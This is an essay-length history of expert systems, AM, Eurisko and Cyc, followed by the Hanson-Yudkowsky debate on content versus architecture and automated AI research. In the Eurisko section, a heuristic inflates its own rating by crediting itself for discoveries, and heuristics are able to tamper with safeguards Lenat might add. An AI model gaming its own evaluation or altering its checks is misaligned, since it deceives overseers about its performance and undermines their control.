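| SACON | Choosing a structural analysis | 170 | About 4 hours per rule |
| MYCIN | Diagnosing and treating infections | 450 | Two years |
| XCON | Checking computer orders | About 3,500 by 1986 | Over 50 person-years after the prototype |

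CLOT took three days to build, but its rules came from a third-year medical student and no experienced physician had refined them, so it is better seen as a first draft than as a finished expert system. SACON's figure leaves out meetings and the time spent deciding what the program should do. Even so, by the end an extra rule for SACON took only about two hours, half the average, so adding knowledge was getting faster.

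The difficulty appeared when people wanted systems with broad coverage. Buchanan cites an estimate that the AL/X system grew by about two rules a week once its builders had found and corrected the errors. At that rate, a system with 6,000 rules would take nearly 60 years to build. The medical program INTERNIST covered about 500 diseases, but this took more than ten years of full-time work by a senior physician, with help from colleagues and students. Its knowledge of each disease was also fairly shallow.

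### XCON and the cost of upkeep

The best-documented large system is XCON, which began as a research program named R1. Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) used it to check customers' computer orders, add missing parts and work out how everything fitted together. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, count it as a success because it handled more than 97% of orders for one major line of machines and saved DEC a lot of money.

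Before XCON, DEC's technical staff already knew how to put together orders, but the company lacked a practical way to represent that knowledge in software. It had tried three times to automate the work with ordinary programming and failed each time. According to Bobrow and colleagues, one reason was that ordinary code made it hard to see how pieces of knowledge affected one another, or to add more.

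XCON's rule-based prototype, with about 700 rules, was ready for testing in 1980. Over the following years the system grew to about 3,500 rules and took more than 50 person-years of work. That is about a working week for each added rule, compared with half a day for SACON, although the XCON figure includes all programming and testing. Around half of the new rules let XCON handle more types of computer or do extra jobs, such as planning the layout of cables. Most of the others corrected or refined what it already did. XCON therefore grew partly because it was successful and DEC kept finding more for it to do.

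By 1987 XCON had 6,200 rules. Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987), in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME*, report that the system was becoming harder to change and that about half of its rules changed every year. That is about 60 rules a week, just to keep up with new products. Wright (1993) calls this upkeep the system's most serious drawback and cites DEC's estimate that 40% to 50% of the product knowledge changed each year.

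The difficulty of upkeep is partly a shortage of content, since somebody has to supply the new facts. But DEC could easily get the facts about a new disk drive, because it made the drive. Fitting them into thousands of existing rules without breaking anything was harder, so DEC developed a new rule language, RIME, and rewrote the system in it. Richards (2009), in *Two decades of Ripple Down Rules research*, says that the designers of traditional approaches had given little thought to maintenance because they expected to produce a complete model at the start. Ripple Down Rules, one alternative, add each correction as an exception to the rule that gave the wrong result, so that the change does not disturb other cases.

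### Brittleness and uncertainty

Expert systems were also brittle, meaning they could fail badly just outside their specialty. MYCIN considered a fixed list of 120 organisms. If a patient was ill from something else, MYCIN could at best find little support for any of them. In 1981, Buchanan listed "little knowledge of own scope and limitations" among the general weaknesses of expert systems and advised builders to avoid problems that required an open-ended amount of common sense.

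It is debatable whether this counts as a shortage of knowledge. A program with far more knowledge about the world might have recognised when a case was unusual. But MYCIN's rules put causes, statistical patterns, definitions and rules of thumb into the same form, so the program could not tell them apart. A physician can reason from causes when the usual patterns fail. Adding more rules in the same format would have let MYCIN cover more cases, but would not have enabled it to reason in this way.

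MYCIN's handling of uncertainty was a weakness of method. The number attached to a rule was supposed to measure how much the evidence should increase belief in the conclusion. For supporting evidence, it roughly corresponded to

(P(*h* | *e*) − P(*h*)) / (1 − P(*h*))

where P(*h*) is the probability of the conclusion before seeing the evidence and P(*h* | *e*) is the probability afterwards. If the chance of *Pseudomonas* rises from 20% to 68%, the formula gives 0.48/0.8 = 0.6, the strength in Rule 85. In practice the experts' numbers also reflected how dangerous it would be to leave an infection untreated. *Major Lessons from This Work* concedes that the attempt to justify the system by probability theory was flawed.

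This did little harm in MYCIN, where usually only a few rules applied to any one conclusion, but it would have mattered more in a larger system. Ten rules with a strength of 0.4 combine to give 0.994, even if all ten reflect the same underlying fact, so with enough rules almost every conclusion looks certain. A proper probabilistic treatment would have avoided some of this, but it needed many more numbers than the team could get from its experts, so the team used the weaker method partly to cope with a shortage of knowledge.

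But this did not explain the limits of expert systems in general. SACON's rules did not use degrees of certainty. XCON's difficulties came from the number of rules and how often they changed.

### Computers, users and learning

Some obstacles had little to do with knowledge or inference. Early versions of DENDRAL had to fit into a very small computer memory, so its builders put in only the chemical facts they expected to need, and kept running into missing ones. DEC had to rewrite the language underneath XCON because the original was too slow. Feigenbaum's list of problems facing knowledge engineers included poor hardware, a lack of reusable software and a shortage of trained people. The MYCIN team had always intended to try the program on hospital wards but never did, and retired its infectious disease knowledge base in 1978 despite good test results. Team members attribute this to the practical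 demands of using such a program in a hospital, which more medical rules would not have solved.

The most important missing idea was probably a good general method for learning. With one, the builders of a large system could have replaced much of the interviewing with solved cases and retrained the system when the facts changed. META-DENDRAL and the soybean study showed that this was possible in narrow fields. But Buchanan judged in 1981 that such programs were not ready for widespread use in building knowledge bases, and that any kind of learning still required a program written specially for it.

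On this view, the shortage of knowledge was real, but it was severe because knowledge had to pass through conversations between two people. A better learning method would have eased the shortage more than another year of interviews, but it would not have ended it, because learning needs examples and these were not always available. When DEC released a new computer, XCON had no past orders to learn from, so someone still had to explain how the parts fitted together.

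Learning programs of this period also worked within a vocabulary that people had chosen. The soybean program could combine its 41 features in new ways, but it could not identify an additional feature that would help. Douglas Lenat, who had worked in the same Stanford group, built programs meant to find new concepts on their own.

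## AM, Eurisko and Cyc: programs meant to extend their own knowledge

Lenat wrote AM for his doctoral thesis in 1976. It searched elementary mathematics for concepts worth studying. Its successor, Eurisko, also searched for better heuristics, which makes it an early attempt to automate part of AI research. AM stalled after a promising start, and Eurisko needed a lot of human help. Lenat came to believe that both programs had too little knowledge of the world, and in 1984 he began Cyc, a project to write down common sense by hand. Whether Cyc was a sensible response depends on why the earlier programs ran into trouble, and the people who studied them disagreed about that.

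### How AM worked

AM started with 115 concepts, such as sets, lists and union, and 243 heuristics. Lenat (1981), in *The Nature of Heuristics*, describes each concept as a kind of form with about 20 blanks, or slots, for its definition, examples, generalisations and so on. Most slots were empty at first, so AM had roughly 2,000 small tasks waiting. It kept them on a list called the agenda, along with reasons for doing each one, and repeated three steps:

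1. It took the task with the best reasons, such as finding examples of equal sets.
2. It collected the heuristics attached to that concept and to any more general concept.
3. It ran those heuristics, which could fill in a slot, define a new concept or add tasks to the agenda.

AM tested random pairs of sets for equality and found that hardly any were equal. This triggered a heuristic that added a task to look for looser versions of equality. Other heuristics then removed part of the test from the definition of equality, and one result was the concept of two sets having the same size.

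Another heuristic took any function *f* of two arguments of the same kind and defined a new function to study, *g*(*x*) = *f*(*x*, *x*). If *f* is multiplication, then *g*(*x*) = *x* × *x*, which is squaring. If *f* is addition, *g* is doubling. If *f* is subtraction, *g* is always zero.

A third heuristic was to examine whatever produces unusually small or large results. Applied to the divisors of a number, it picked out numbers with exactly two divisors, the primes. In its longest run, which took an hour of computer time, AM got as far as Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. AM found this pattern in its examples but did not prove anything.

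### Why Lenat thought AM needed more heuristics

Of the first 200 concepts AM defined, Lenat judged 125 acceptable, meaning roughly that mathematicians already had a name for them and that AM had found something non-trivial about them. Only 29 of the next 300 passed, and by then AM was defining things like numbers that are both odd and even.

Lenat's explanation was that AM's heuristics were about sets, but AM had moved on to numbers. To find heuristics that applied to twin primes (pairs such as 11 and 13), AM had to go back through primes, divisors, multiplication and addition to set union, the first concept with any heuristics attached. Adding some concepts from plane geometry caused the same problem, and adding geometry heuristics only delayed it.

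Lenat also gave AM one extra heuristic after its 200th new concept. Under this heuristic, a conjecture is more likely to be useful if it connects a concept with the operations used to define it, so a conjecture linking primes to multiplication is more promising than one linking them to addition. AM then produced 220 poor concepts instead of 271, and 27 good ones instead of 29, which raised its success rate from roughly 10% to 11%. Lenat concluded that a few tens of new heuristics could have kept the rate at its original 62.5%.

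The arithmetic is plausible. If each further heuristic removed another fifth of the poor concepts and none of the good ones, about 13 more would be enough. But AM would still have only 27 good concepts. The experiment shows that an extra heuristic could keep AM from wasting time, but not that it would help AM discover more.

### What Eurisko changed

AM could not write new heuristics, so Lenat tried applying its methods to the heuristics themselves. The results were terrible, and it took years to work out why. Lenat explains in *EURISKO* (1983) that AM had really been editing the short programs, written in the programming language Lisp, that defined mathematical ideas, rather than the ideas themselves.

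Lisp is close enough to mathematics that a small change to a short definition often produces another sensible one. For example, AM's definition of a "set of sets" checked that something was a set whose members were all sets. Replacing "set" with "list" throughout correctly defined a list of lists. But a heuristic consisted of two large blocks of Lisp, one for its conditions and one for its actions. Some blocks were over a page long, and changing something in the middle of a block usually broke it.

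Lenat therefore divided the blocks among dozens of specialised slots. Many heuristics ended by printing a message, for instance, so he created a slot for that step. The average piece of code in a slot shrank from 60 lines to 3. Each slot also held a predictable kind of entry, so the old editing operations again produced meaningful results. Eurisko could also create slots, and needed about one new kind of slot for every seven heuristics it found.

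This was an improvement in method, since the same knowledge became much more useful once Lenat had stored it differently. Lenat tried the program in eight fields:

| Field | What Eurisko did |
|---|---|
| Fleet design for a war game | Won national tournaments in 1981 and 1982 |
| Set theory and number theory | Found 200 interesting concepts in 500 hours, but no powerful new heuristics specific to the field |
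| Lisp programming | Made occasional improvements to its own code and exposed a small bug in the Lisp system |
| Simulated evolution | Found heuristics for combining mutations, which sped up progress greatly compared with random mutation |
| Games in general | Applied general strategies to Go, but did not play well |
| Three-dimensional computer chips | Found a simple device that computes two logical functions at once |
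| Heuristics | Learned from its mistakes not to loosen certain conditions in its own rules |
| Ways of representing knowledge | Split overcrowded slots, such as a chip's list of parts, into more specific ones |

### The fleet tournaments

The war game gave each player an imaginary trillion credits to spend on a fleet of spaceships, under more than 100 pages of rules. Lenat entered 146 concepts from the rules by hand and supplied a conventional fleet of 20 large ships. Eurisko changed the design, simulated battles and looked for differences that might explain who won. It turned these into possible design rules and checked them against earlier battles. If several fit those battles, it built new fleets to decide between them.

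The fleet Eurisko entered in 1981 had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. Most opponents had about 20 ships, each with one huge weapon. A typical battle lasted five exchanges of fire, after which the opponent had no ships left and Eurisko still had more than 40. Nobody connected with the program had played the game before.

The organisers changed the rules for 1982 to remove the features Eurisko had exploited. It won again, this time mostly with fast ships that had no armour. One of its heuristics from the first year still helped, which was that the best choice is usually close to the most extreme one allowed, but not quite there. So Eurisko had learned something reusable, at least within the same game.

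Every morning, Lenat went through the results of the night's runs, deleted heuristics that looked wrong and rewarded the good ones. He gave himself about 60% of the credit for the win and the program about 40%, and thought that neither could have won without the other. The program came up with all the innovative designs, but Lenat recognized some whose value it had missed, and removed errors that would have wasted enormous amounts of time.

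Eurisko mostly found loopholes. Under the rules, a hit on a ship's crew reduced their number to the next lower power of ten. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, still enough to run the ship. This was a good way to win the tournament but had little to do with real navies.

### Rewriting its own code

Eurisko stored a description of its own control loop in the same form as its other concepts. Lenat originally intended this to let the program improve the loop, but its changes "always resulted in bugs". He blamed the program's "inadequate mastery of programming, of models of learning, and so on". By this account, a lack of knowledge stopped Eurisko from improving its basic method.

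That is plausible, since only about half of Eurisko's own functions had descriptions it could consult. But Lenat did not report filling in the rest to see whether the changes improved. He also observed that almost any random change to a large program causes an error, so a better way of choosing changes might have helped as much as more facts about programming.

Changing heuristics was easier but had its own dangers. One of the first heuristics Eurisko produced soon had nearly the highest possible rating. Lenat eventually discovered that it added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the program made a valuable conjecture. Heuristics had access to all of Eurisko's code, including any safeguard Lenat might add, so he had to put a small part of the program beyond their reach.

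### Fields where a program can gather its own data

Eurisko could try out any fleet by simulating a battle. In 1981, Lenat pointed out that very few fields let a program collect data automatically like this. A program might propose promising experiments in molecular biology, but with the technology of the time, people had to carry them out. The best exceptions were mathematics, programming and games, because a computer can contain everything there is to observe in them. Lenat also included the study of heuristics, since a program can record how well its own rules work.

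Simulation makes more fields accessible, but a program can learn only what is already implicit in the simulator. Given a simulator based on Newton's physics, Lenat wrote, a program might rediscover Newton's laws but not Einstein's. Eurisko's chip designs described paths for electric current, and James Gibbons, a Stanford engineer, was to work out how to build any interesting ones in hardware.

Easy testing was not enough for Eurisko to succeed. It could check its ideas in number theory without outside help but found no powerful heuristics there. Lenat suspected that great mathematicians had left little to find by simple methods, or that Eurisko's mathematical knowledge was organised too rigidly.

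Testing also took more work when the program moved from concepts to heuristics. Judging a concept might take a few examples, but judging a heuristic could mean using it to produce a dozen concepts and then judging those. Lenat thought this took about ten times the effort. AI researchers have a similar problem, because they usually have to train models with a new method to find out how good it is.

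### Three diagnoses of the stall

By 1987, Lenat had given three different explanations for AM's failure to keep making discoveries, as Dietterich (1987), in *Lenat's AM program*, pointed out:

- AM had no heuristics for the new fields it reached.
- AM's way of representing concepts suited elementary mathematics by luck and then stopped working well.
- AM lacked general knowledge about the world.

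The first explanation, missing heuristics, fits the idea that knowledge was the bottleneck, because heuristics are content. The evidence for this explanation is AM's long search for advice about twin primes and the modest effect of the extra heuristic.

Lenat and Brown's *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* focuses on representation, which is a matter of method. As AM ran, its definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and the old edits stopped producing much of value. But AM was also moving away from the subject its heuristics covered, so we can't separate the two explanations from AM's record alone. Eurisko provides better evidence, because Lenat shortened the pieces of code and the edits began to work again. However, this took six years, and the program changed in other ways in that time.

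The third explanation is that AM and Eurisko needed "a massive fraction of consensus reality already in the machine". Consensus reality means what almost everyone knows, such as that water flows downhill. But it is hard to see how such knowledge would have helped AM with twin primes. Lenat had counted Eurisko's lack of common sense as an advantage in the fleet game, since the program had few preconceptions about what a good fleet looked like. The economist Robin Hanson later used Lenat's experience in arguments about how quickly AI could improve itself.

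Dietterich objected that nobody had tested any of these explanations properly, and suggested another: AM's operations for creating concepts may have produced so many interesting ones that almost any search would have found some. Wei-Min Shen, a student at Carnegie Mellon University, had written a program that applied a set of operations by brute force and rediscovered many of AM's concepts, including multiplication, squaring and square roots. This suggests that AM's heuristics deserve less credit for its early success, though it does less to explain why AM later stalled.

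In *Discovery Systems*, Haase (1987) found a more specific fault while rebuilding parts of AM and Eurisko. AM reached arithmetic through a heuristic called CANONIZE, which looked for a standard form for things that were alike in some way. For lists of the same length, it replaced every item with the symbol T, so any list of three items became T, T, T. Lenat named these standard lists "Numbers", and AM then used them to define addition and multiplication.

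However, CANONIZE could recognise only a few simple kinds of likeness between lists, and its results had too little structure for it to work on. AM used it successfully once. A more general version might, for example, have grouped numbers by their remainders after division and treated the groups as new objects. Haase concluded that a discovery program must be able to use its discoveries to make further ones, and that heuristics like CANONIZE contributed significantly to AM's failure.

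More facts about numbers would not have fixed CANONIZE. Haase's own program, Cyrano, included a more general version of CANONIZE, but in 1987 Cyrano was not far enough along to show whether this solved the problem.

Outsiders also found it hard to judge any of these accounts. Ritchie and Hanna (1984) used AM as an example of AI research that produces impressive performance without making its techniques clear enough for others to build on. Testing the explanations would have required versions of AM that differed in only one respect, such as their heuristics or their representation.

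A lack of general knowledge is the weakest of the three explanations, at least for AM. AM's trouble seems to have come from some combination of missing heuristics and methods that worked only on simple material. But Lenat chose to work on general knowledge next.

### The breadth hypothesis

The idea behind that choice made more sense for expert systems, which had to deal with the everyday world. Lenat and Feigenbaum (1987) called it the breadth hypothesis in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*. Under this hypothesis, intelligent behaviour in unexpected situations often requires falling back on increasingly general knowledge or drawing analogies with specific knowledge from distant fields.

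An engineer with an unfamiliar faulty circuit can apply general knowledge of electronics, then think of electricity as water and look for leaks, and finally try hitting the device. A program that knows only about skin diseases has no broader knowledge to fall back on. If someone described a ten-year-old car with reddish spots on its body, the program might diagnose measles.

Lenat and Feigenbaum admitted that they had less evidence for this than for Feigenbaum's knowledge principle. They were more confident that methods were not the obstacle. They thought researchers already understood deduction, induction and analogy well enough that the bottleneck was knowledge, and that intelligent behaviour did not require a sophisticated new way of controlling a program's reasoning.

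### The plan for Cyc

Cyc began at the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, a research company in Austin, Texas. In *CYC*, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) planned to cover a one-volume encyclopedia in about ten years. A small group would first encode some 400 articles, chosen to be as different from one another as possible. A staff of 10 to 50 people would then add about 30,000 more by copying the most similar existing entry and changing the details. For example, an entry on one metal alloy could start as a copy of an entry on another. At a paragraph per person per day, this would take around 150 person-years.

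The team used the articles partly to discover what their readers already knew. One of the first was about coke, the fuel made from coal. To represent its three sentences, the team also had to explain that fuels store energy for later use, and that people run an industrial process only if its products are worth more than its ingredients.

At first, every article needed dozens of these common-sense additions. Lenat and colleagues guessed that the number would fall to about one for every ten articles after the first few thousand. They excluded knowledge of what things look like.

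They also expected Cyc to become easier to teach as it grew, because people learn new things by comparing them with what they already know. If Cyc stored the fact that treating a disease is like fighting a war, it could suggest a medical version of a rule about sending infiltrators behind enemy lines. The plan mentioned reading only as a possible later aid. If the staff fell behind, connecting Cyc to a language program might let it read some of the remaining articles itself.

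Ten years later, reading had become central to Cyc. In another article called *CYC*, Lenat (1995) described the hand-entered knowledge as a critical mass that would enable Cyc to learn more through reading and machine learning, beginning in the mid-1990s. The argument for entering so much by hand was that a program needs common sense to read but can't easily get it without reading. For example, in the sentence "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence", "they" means the police. Replacing "feared" with "advocated" makes "they" mean the demonstrators. Lenat did not think that word statistics could settle what such pronouns refer to. Someone therefore had to supply the first million or so facts, and Lenat recalled beginning the project with "little chance of success".

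### What became of Cyc

By 1995, the team had spent about 100 person-years on Cyc and entered roughly a million assertions about 100,000 concepts. A typical assertion was that you can usually see people's noses but not their hearts.

They had also made fundamental changes to the format. The original system of concepts and slots was awkward for statements like "Austin is between Dallas and San Antonio", which relates three things, so they replaced it with a form of mathematical logic. They dropped numerical degrees of certainty because dozens of people were making up numbers for hundreds of thousands of rules. Instead, Cyc treated most assertions as true unless there was a reason to doubt them, and compared arguments for and against. They also sorted assertions into contexts, because some apply only in certain conditions. Facts about seeing noses, for example, don't apply in total darkness.

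Cyc eventually grew to 30 million rules and took 2,000 person-years and $200 million over 40 years, according to Liu's *Cyc*. Liu finds no evidence that the system achieved general intelligence, and says the secrecy of Cycorp, the company that took over the project, made matters worse. According to *Obituary for Cyc* (2025), Lenat repeatedly predicted an imminent breakthrough that never came.

The totals suggest that Cyc never became much better at absorbing knowledge. The first million assertions took 100 person-years, or 10,000 per person-year. The next 29 million took about 1,900 person-years, or roughly 15,000 per person-year. The comparison is rough, because the later figures may count assertions differently and include more work on other things. But if Cyc had begun to learn by reading, the rate should have risen by far more than half.

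Cyc found some practical uses. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reported that Lucid, a company set up to sell the technology, was working with the Cleveland Clinic to find patients for clinical studies. A doctor could type a request in ordinary English, and the system was meant to explain why each patient was chosen. The project still involved adding new medical information to the knowledge base.

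### Why Cyc failed to take off

Lenat had expected about a million hand-made assertions to be enough for Cyc to start learning, and he and Feigenbaum had guessed that writers can assume at most a few million shared facts and experiences. Cyc passed both figures by a wide margin, which weakens the simplest defence of it, that it still had too little knowledge. The real threshold may be much higher, but nobody seems to have had a way to estimate it in advance, and without an estimate no amount of failure could count against the claim that Cyc just needed more knowledge.

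Cyc may also have had the wrong kind of knowledge. Its staff recorded what people could put into words and left out what things look like. The soybean study had already suggested that experts recognise more than they can explain, and the same is probably true of ordinary people in everyday situations.

The format is harder to judge. The changes made before 1995 let the team state more kinds of facts, but Cyc still did not learn by reading. Perhaps no system of explicit statements would have worked, however well designed. To find out, someone would have had to put the same knowledge into different formats and compare the results, which Cycorp's secrecy made difficult for outsiders.

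The lack of a good learning method seems the most important problem. Lenat's team had postponed machine learning and language understanding because they believed both needed a large knowledge base first. This turned out to be wrong, since language models learn from raw text with no hand-written common sense. Current models easily work out who "they" are in the sentences about the police.

Even with the right idea, however, Cyc might still have failed in 1984, because language models also need vast amounts of digital text and computing power, and Lenat's team had neither. Cyc tested what happens when people keep adding content to a system that cannot learn much from it, so it could not show whether a system with a good learning method would run short of content.

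## The argument from that history to automated AI research

The history of expert systems and Cyc suggests an argument about what would happen if AI systems took over AI research:

1. What an AI system can do depends mainly on how much content it has.
2. This content comes from outside the system, and a cleverer system can't get it much faster.
3. Automating AI research mainly speeds up the search for new methods.

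If all three premises are true, automated research would speed up AI progress much less than the added research effort suggests.

DENDRAL and PUFF are good evidence that content matters, but the conclusion also requires that content be hard to replace with better methods (a low *s* in the earlier formula) and that it stay scarce. To show that it will stay scarce, the argument needs a premise about where content comes from.

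### Hanson's version

Robin Hanson, an economist who had earlier spent nine years as an AI researcher, came close to making this argument in 2008. He was in a long blog debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects that exchange and a second debate they held in person in 2011. "Foom" was their word for an AI that improves itself so quickly that it leaves everyone else behind. Yudkowsky thought a single AI might do this within weeks or even hours, and Hanson thought this very unlikely.

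Hanson distinguished a system's architecture, meaning its most important and least modular features, from its content, the many small parts that people can add or change separately. Lenat had concluded from Eurisko that "architecture is overrated" and that AI systems learn slowly mainly because they know so little. Hanson found this plausible. He also quoted Lenat and his Cyc collaborator R. V. Guha, who in 1993 called content the bottleneck for AI and wrote that "sooner or later, someone has to bite the Content bullet".

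Hanson's own experience in AI supported the same view. New architectures seemed to him mostly rearrangements of old ones. He thought researchers spent too much effort on architectures for "systems starved for content", partly because academics find it hard to publish small additions to a large project.

Hanson saw a similar pattern in other technologies. In 1962, the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart proposed building computer tools that would help his team build better tools. By 1968 the team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, but its tools never made it dramatically more productive, and it lost most of its funding a few years later. Hanson doubted that seeing modern software would have helped the team much. Good tools also depend on thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

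Hanson roughly estimated how much architecture would have to contribute to a foom. If researchers found twenty deep insights and each one made a system twice as effective, the total gain would be 2²⁰, or about a million. He thought a weak AI would have to improve by more than twenty orders of magnitude, or over sixty doublings, to overtake the world. Yudkowsky thought this was too high and suggested two to six orders of magnitude between the point where an AI's self-improvement took off and its invention of advanced nanotechnology. Twenty such insights would be enough for that. In 2011 he guessed that AI needed about ten more major insights.

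One difference between Hanson's argument and the numbered one is that he was arguing against a single project pulling far ahead of the others. He accepted that the AI industry as a whole might grow very quickly, with developers sharing content and using it to produce more, so his argument didn't require content to arrive at a fixed pace.

The other difference is what counts as content. Hanson said in 2011 that if an improved mind owed its power to a million little pieces, he would call most of them content, while Yudkowsky might call them architecture. A slightly better training schedule is a new method, but Hanson would probably have counted it as content. Automated researchers might be very good at finding thousands of improvements like that. So even if Hanson is right that progress comes from accumulating details, automated research could still speed it up a great deal.

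His support for Cyc weakened over time. In 2008 he called the size and scope of its knowledge base "truly spectacular" and expected serious AI projects to import it if knowledge mattered as much as Lenat thought. In 2011 he conceded that Cyc still did not learn fast. He wrote that perhaps it had too little content, "or perhaps Lenat sought the wrong content or format". The point about format matters because if a system's ability to learn from its content depends on the format, then Cyc's problem was at least partly one of method.

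### Knowing things and being able to learn them

Yudkowsky thought that almost everything in Cyc was "fake knowledge". He proposed testing any AI program by replacing all the English names inside it with random symbols and seeing what it could still do. The chess program Deep Blue would play exactly as before. He thought Cyc would be left with a little simple mathematics, because the rest of its apparent knowledge depended on people reading the names. Hanson objected that the same treatment would ruin a person's ability to converse, so it was a terrible test of the knowledge behind that ability.

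At the start of training, every word is just an arbitrary number to a language model, which is roughly the condition Yudkowsky's test would leave Cyc in. The model then learns what to do with each word from how people use it. This supports Yudkowsky's criticism of Cyc, but the model gets its knowledge from a vast amount of human writing, which fits Hanson's view that a capable system needs a lot of content.

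Yudkowsky's main evidence for the importance of architecture was the difference between humans and chimpanzees. Their brains have nearly the same layout, though the human brain is about four times as large. Yet nobody can explain to a chimpanzee that Paris is the capital of France, no matter how many facts they give it. Yudkowsky concluded that intelligence is mostly the ability to learn, and that a modest change in the brain let humans learn far more.

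Hanson replied that the decisive change was culture. Language let people pass on what they had learned, so each generation started with more knowledge than the last. He argued that if a group of people with slightly better brains were left in a forest, the rest of humanity would still outcompete them because it has so much more accumulated knowledge.

These accounts are compatible. A change in the brain could have made culture possible, and culture could then have produced most of the difference in power. In that case, there is no single correct way to divide the credit between them.

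In the 2011 debate, Yudkowsky said that Hanson's argument requires both that a mind needs content and that there is no "master trick" for learning or producing it. He gave science as an example of such a trick, because people used the same experimental method in chemistry and biology and then quickly developed the specialised skills for each. Hanson answered that most innovation consists of small gains, as in the gradual improvement of locomotives. Yudkowsky agreed that progress would eventually look like that, but expected some very large insights first.

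### Learning from raw data

Pretraining has since turned out to be something like a master trick for AI. Much of the content that Lenat's team tried to enter by hand already existed or later appeared on the web for other reasons. A better learning method and much more compute made it usable.

Probably the best objection to the argument from history is that the shortage of knowledge that held back expert systems turned out to be largely a shortage of good learning methods. Anyone who now says that AI is short of content could be making the same mistake.

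But learning from raw data removed only the work of turning knowledge into rules. People still had to have the knowledge and record it. The web held decades of such records, a large unused stock that a laboratory can benefit from discovering only once. Other stocks may exist, such as video or companies' internal records, and a new method might make them useful too.

Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes Yudkowsky's later debate with Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who replaced Hanson as the main defender of gradual progress. Yudkowsky said that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, had a "weirdly shallow kind of generality". In his view, it could handle many subjects because it had memorised shallow patterns from larger and more varied datasets, but it still lacked some deep aspects of architecture.

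Yudkowsky attributes much of what GPT-3 could do to data, but doesn't think we can infer much from this about a system with a better architecture. Christiano argued for gradual progress mainly on the grounds that someone will build an AI that is mediocre at improving itself before anyone builds one that is great at it. His argument didn't depend on a shortage of content either.

### Sutton's "Bitter Lesson"

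Rich Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, took a third position in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson". He argued that general methods that can use ever more compute win in the long run. Researchers like to build their own understanding of a subject into their programs. This helps at first, but progress then levels off, and a simpler approach based on search or learning overtakes theirs once computers are fast enough.

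His examples include chess, where programs that searched enormous numbers of moves beat programs designed around human ideas of good play. In speech recognition, statistical methods overtook systems that used expert knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, researchers replaced hand-designed detectors for edges and shapes with networks that learn their own.

Cyc fits this pattern well, so the essay counts against Lenat's programme. But it also gives little support to Yudkowsky's belief in deep insights, since the winning methods were often fairly simple and depended more on faster computers than on a theory of intelligence. Hanson similarly observed in 2011 that most AI successes come when hardware gets cheap enough to run old methods "more vigorously".

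Sutton criticised knowledge that researchers build in by hand. Content still matters under his argument, because a learning system has to learn from something. In chess and Go, the rules let a program produce as many games as its computers can play, but the statistical speech recognisers needed recordings of people talking. The essay leaves open what happens when compute keeps growing and the recordings run out.

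Sutton's view also suggests that a shortage of chips could limit the speed-up from automated research, even in a laboratory with plenty of data.

### Getting content faster

The premise that cleverer systems can't get content much faster is false for content that already exists. In Yudkowsky's 2011 scenario, a small team builds an AI from a few key insights, and the AI then downloads the content it needs from the internet and absorbs it very quickly. He thought such a system would still need content, but less than people do, and that it could get this content easily.

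Content is also easy to copy once a model has learned it. A new doctor needs years of training even if thousands of others have already had it, whereas a laboratory can copy a trained model as easily as any other large file. But copying a model a thousand times adds no new knowledge, while hiring a thousand specialists would, because each would know something the others didn't.

Sharing between different AI systems is harder, and Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about how hard it would be. Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that even two AIs running the same code would represent what they learned in different internal languages. He expected each project to download raw data and learn everything again. Hanson expected designs to become more alike as the technology matured, which would make sharing easier.

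Designs did become more alike, and most leading language models are now some kind of Transformer. Developers routinely adapt a model trained for one purpose to another. They can also merge the knowledge of two models by averaging their parameters, but this usually works only if both began as copies of the same partly trained model. A more flexible method is to train one model on another's output, as in distillation. Hanson was right about designs, but laboratories still do a lot of the relearning Yudkowsky described.

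The premise is harder to defend for new content, because getting it may require an experiment. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) considers the objection that fast thinking is useless without equally fast ways to observe and affect the world, and he accepts that it applies to some fields. If astronomers thought twice as fast, he writes, they might just be "twice as frustrated about telescope time". Mathematicians are at the other extreme, since they hardly need to wait for anything except their own thoughts.

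He believes most fields are closer to mathematics in this respect. His evidence is that most laboratories close at night so researchers can sleep, while astronomers and particle physicists schedule every minute on their instruments. If equipment were the main limit elsewhere, other laboratories would keep theirs running too. If faster thinking did make equipment the limit, people would have a much stronger reason to invest in faster equipment.

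Yudkowsky conceded that a need for experiments might prevent an extremely fast takeoff, because building new instruments takes longer than rewriting an algorithm. But he argued that a very capable AI could get far more out of existing data. His main example was predicting the shapes of proteins, which he thought an AI might be able to do by reasoning alone.

DeepMind's AlphaFold has since predicted the shapes of most proteins accurately without new laboratory work on each one, which supports Yudkowsky's point about existing data. But it learned from more than 100,000 structures that experimenters had measured over several decades, and even a very good method would have had much less to learn from without them.

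The test of whether laboratories close at night is less encouraging when applied to AI research. AI companies run their chips day and night, much as astronomers use their telescopes, which suggests that equipment already limits AI research to some extent, though the scarce input is compute rather than content.

### What AI researchers would work on

The premise that automation mainly speeds up the search for methods seems too strong. Human AI researchers spend a lot of their time on content. They filter web pages, write practice tasks and look for mistakes in graders. AI systems could do all of this too. If better data gives larger gains than better methods, a sensible laboratory would assign most of its automated researchers to data.

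TEIRESIAS and META-DENDRAL were early attempts to automate knowledge engineering. A modern AI system could also interview thousands of experts at once, which no knowledge engineer could do, so the limit would then be the experts' time.

A weaker premise is easier to defend. AI researchers can quickly produce content that a computer can check, and they can quickly improve methods where small experiments are informative, but they would be slower to produce content that depends on people or physical events. This premise depends on the one before it, because if AI researchers can get outside content sooner, they are not limited to improving methods. The argument therefore depends mostly on how much of the content that future systems need must come from outside, and how long it takes to get.

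### Feedback and the missing input

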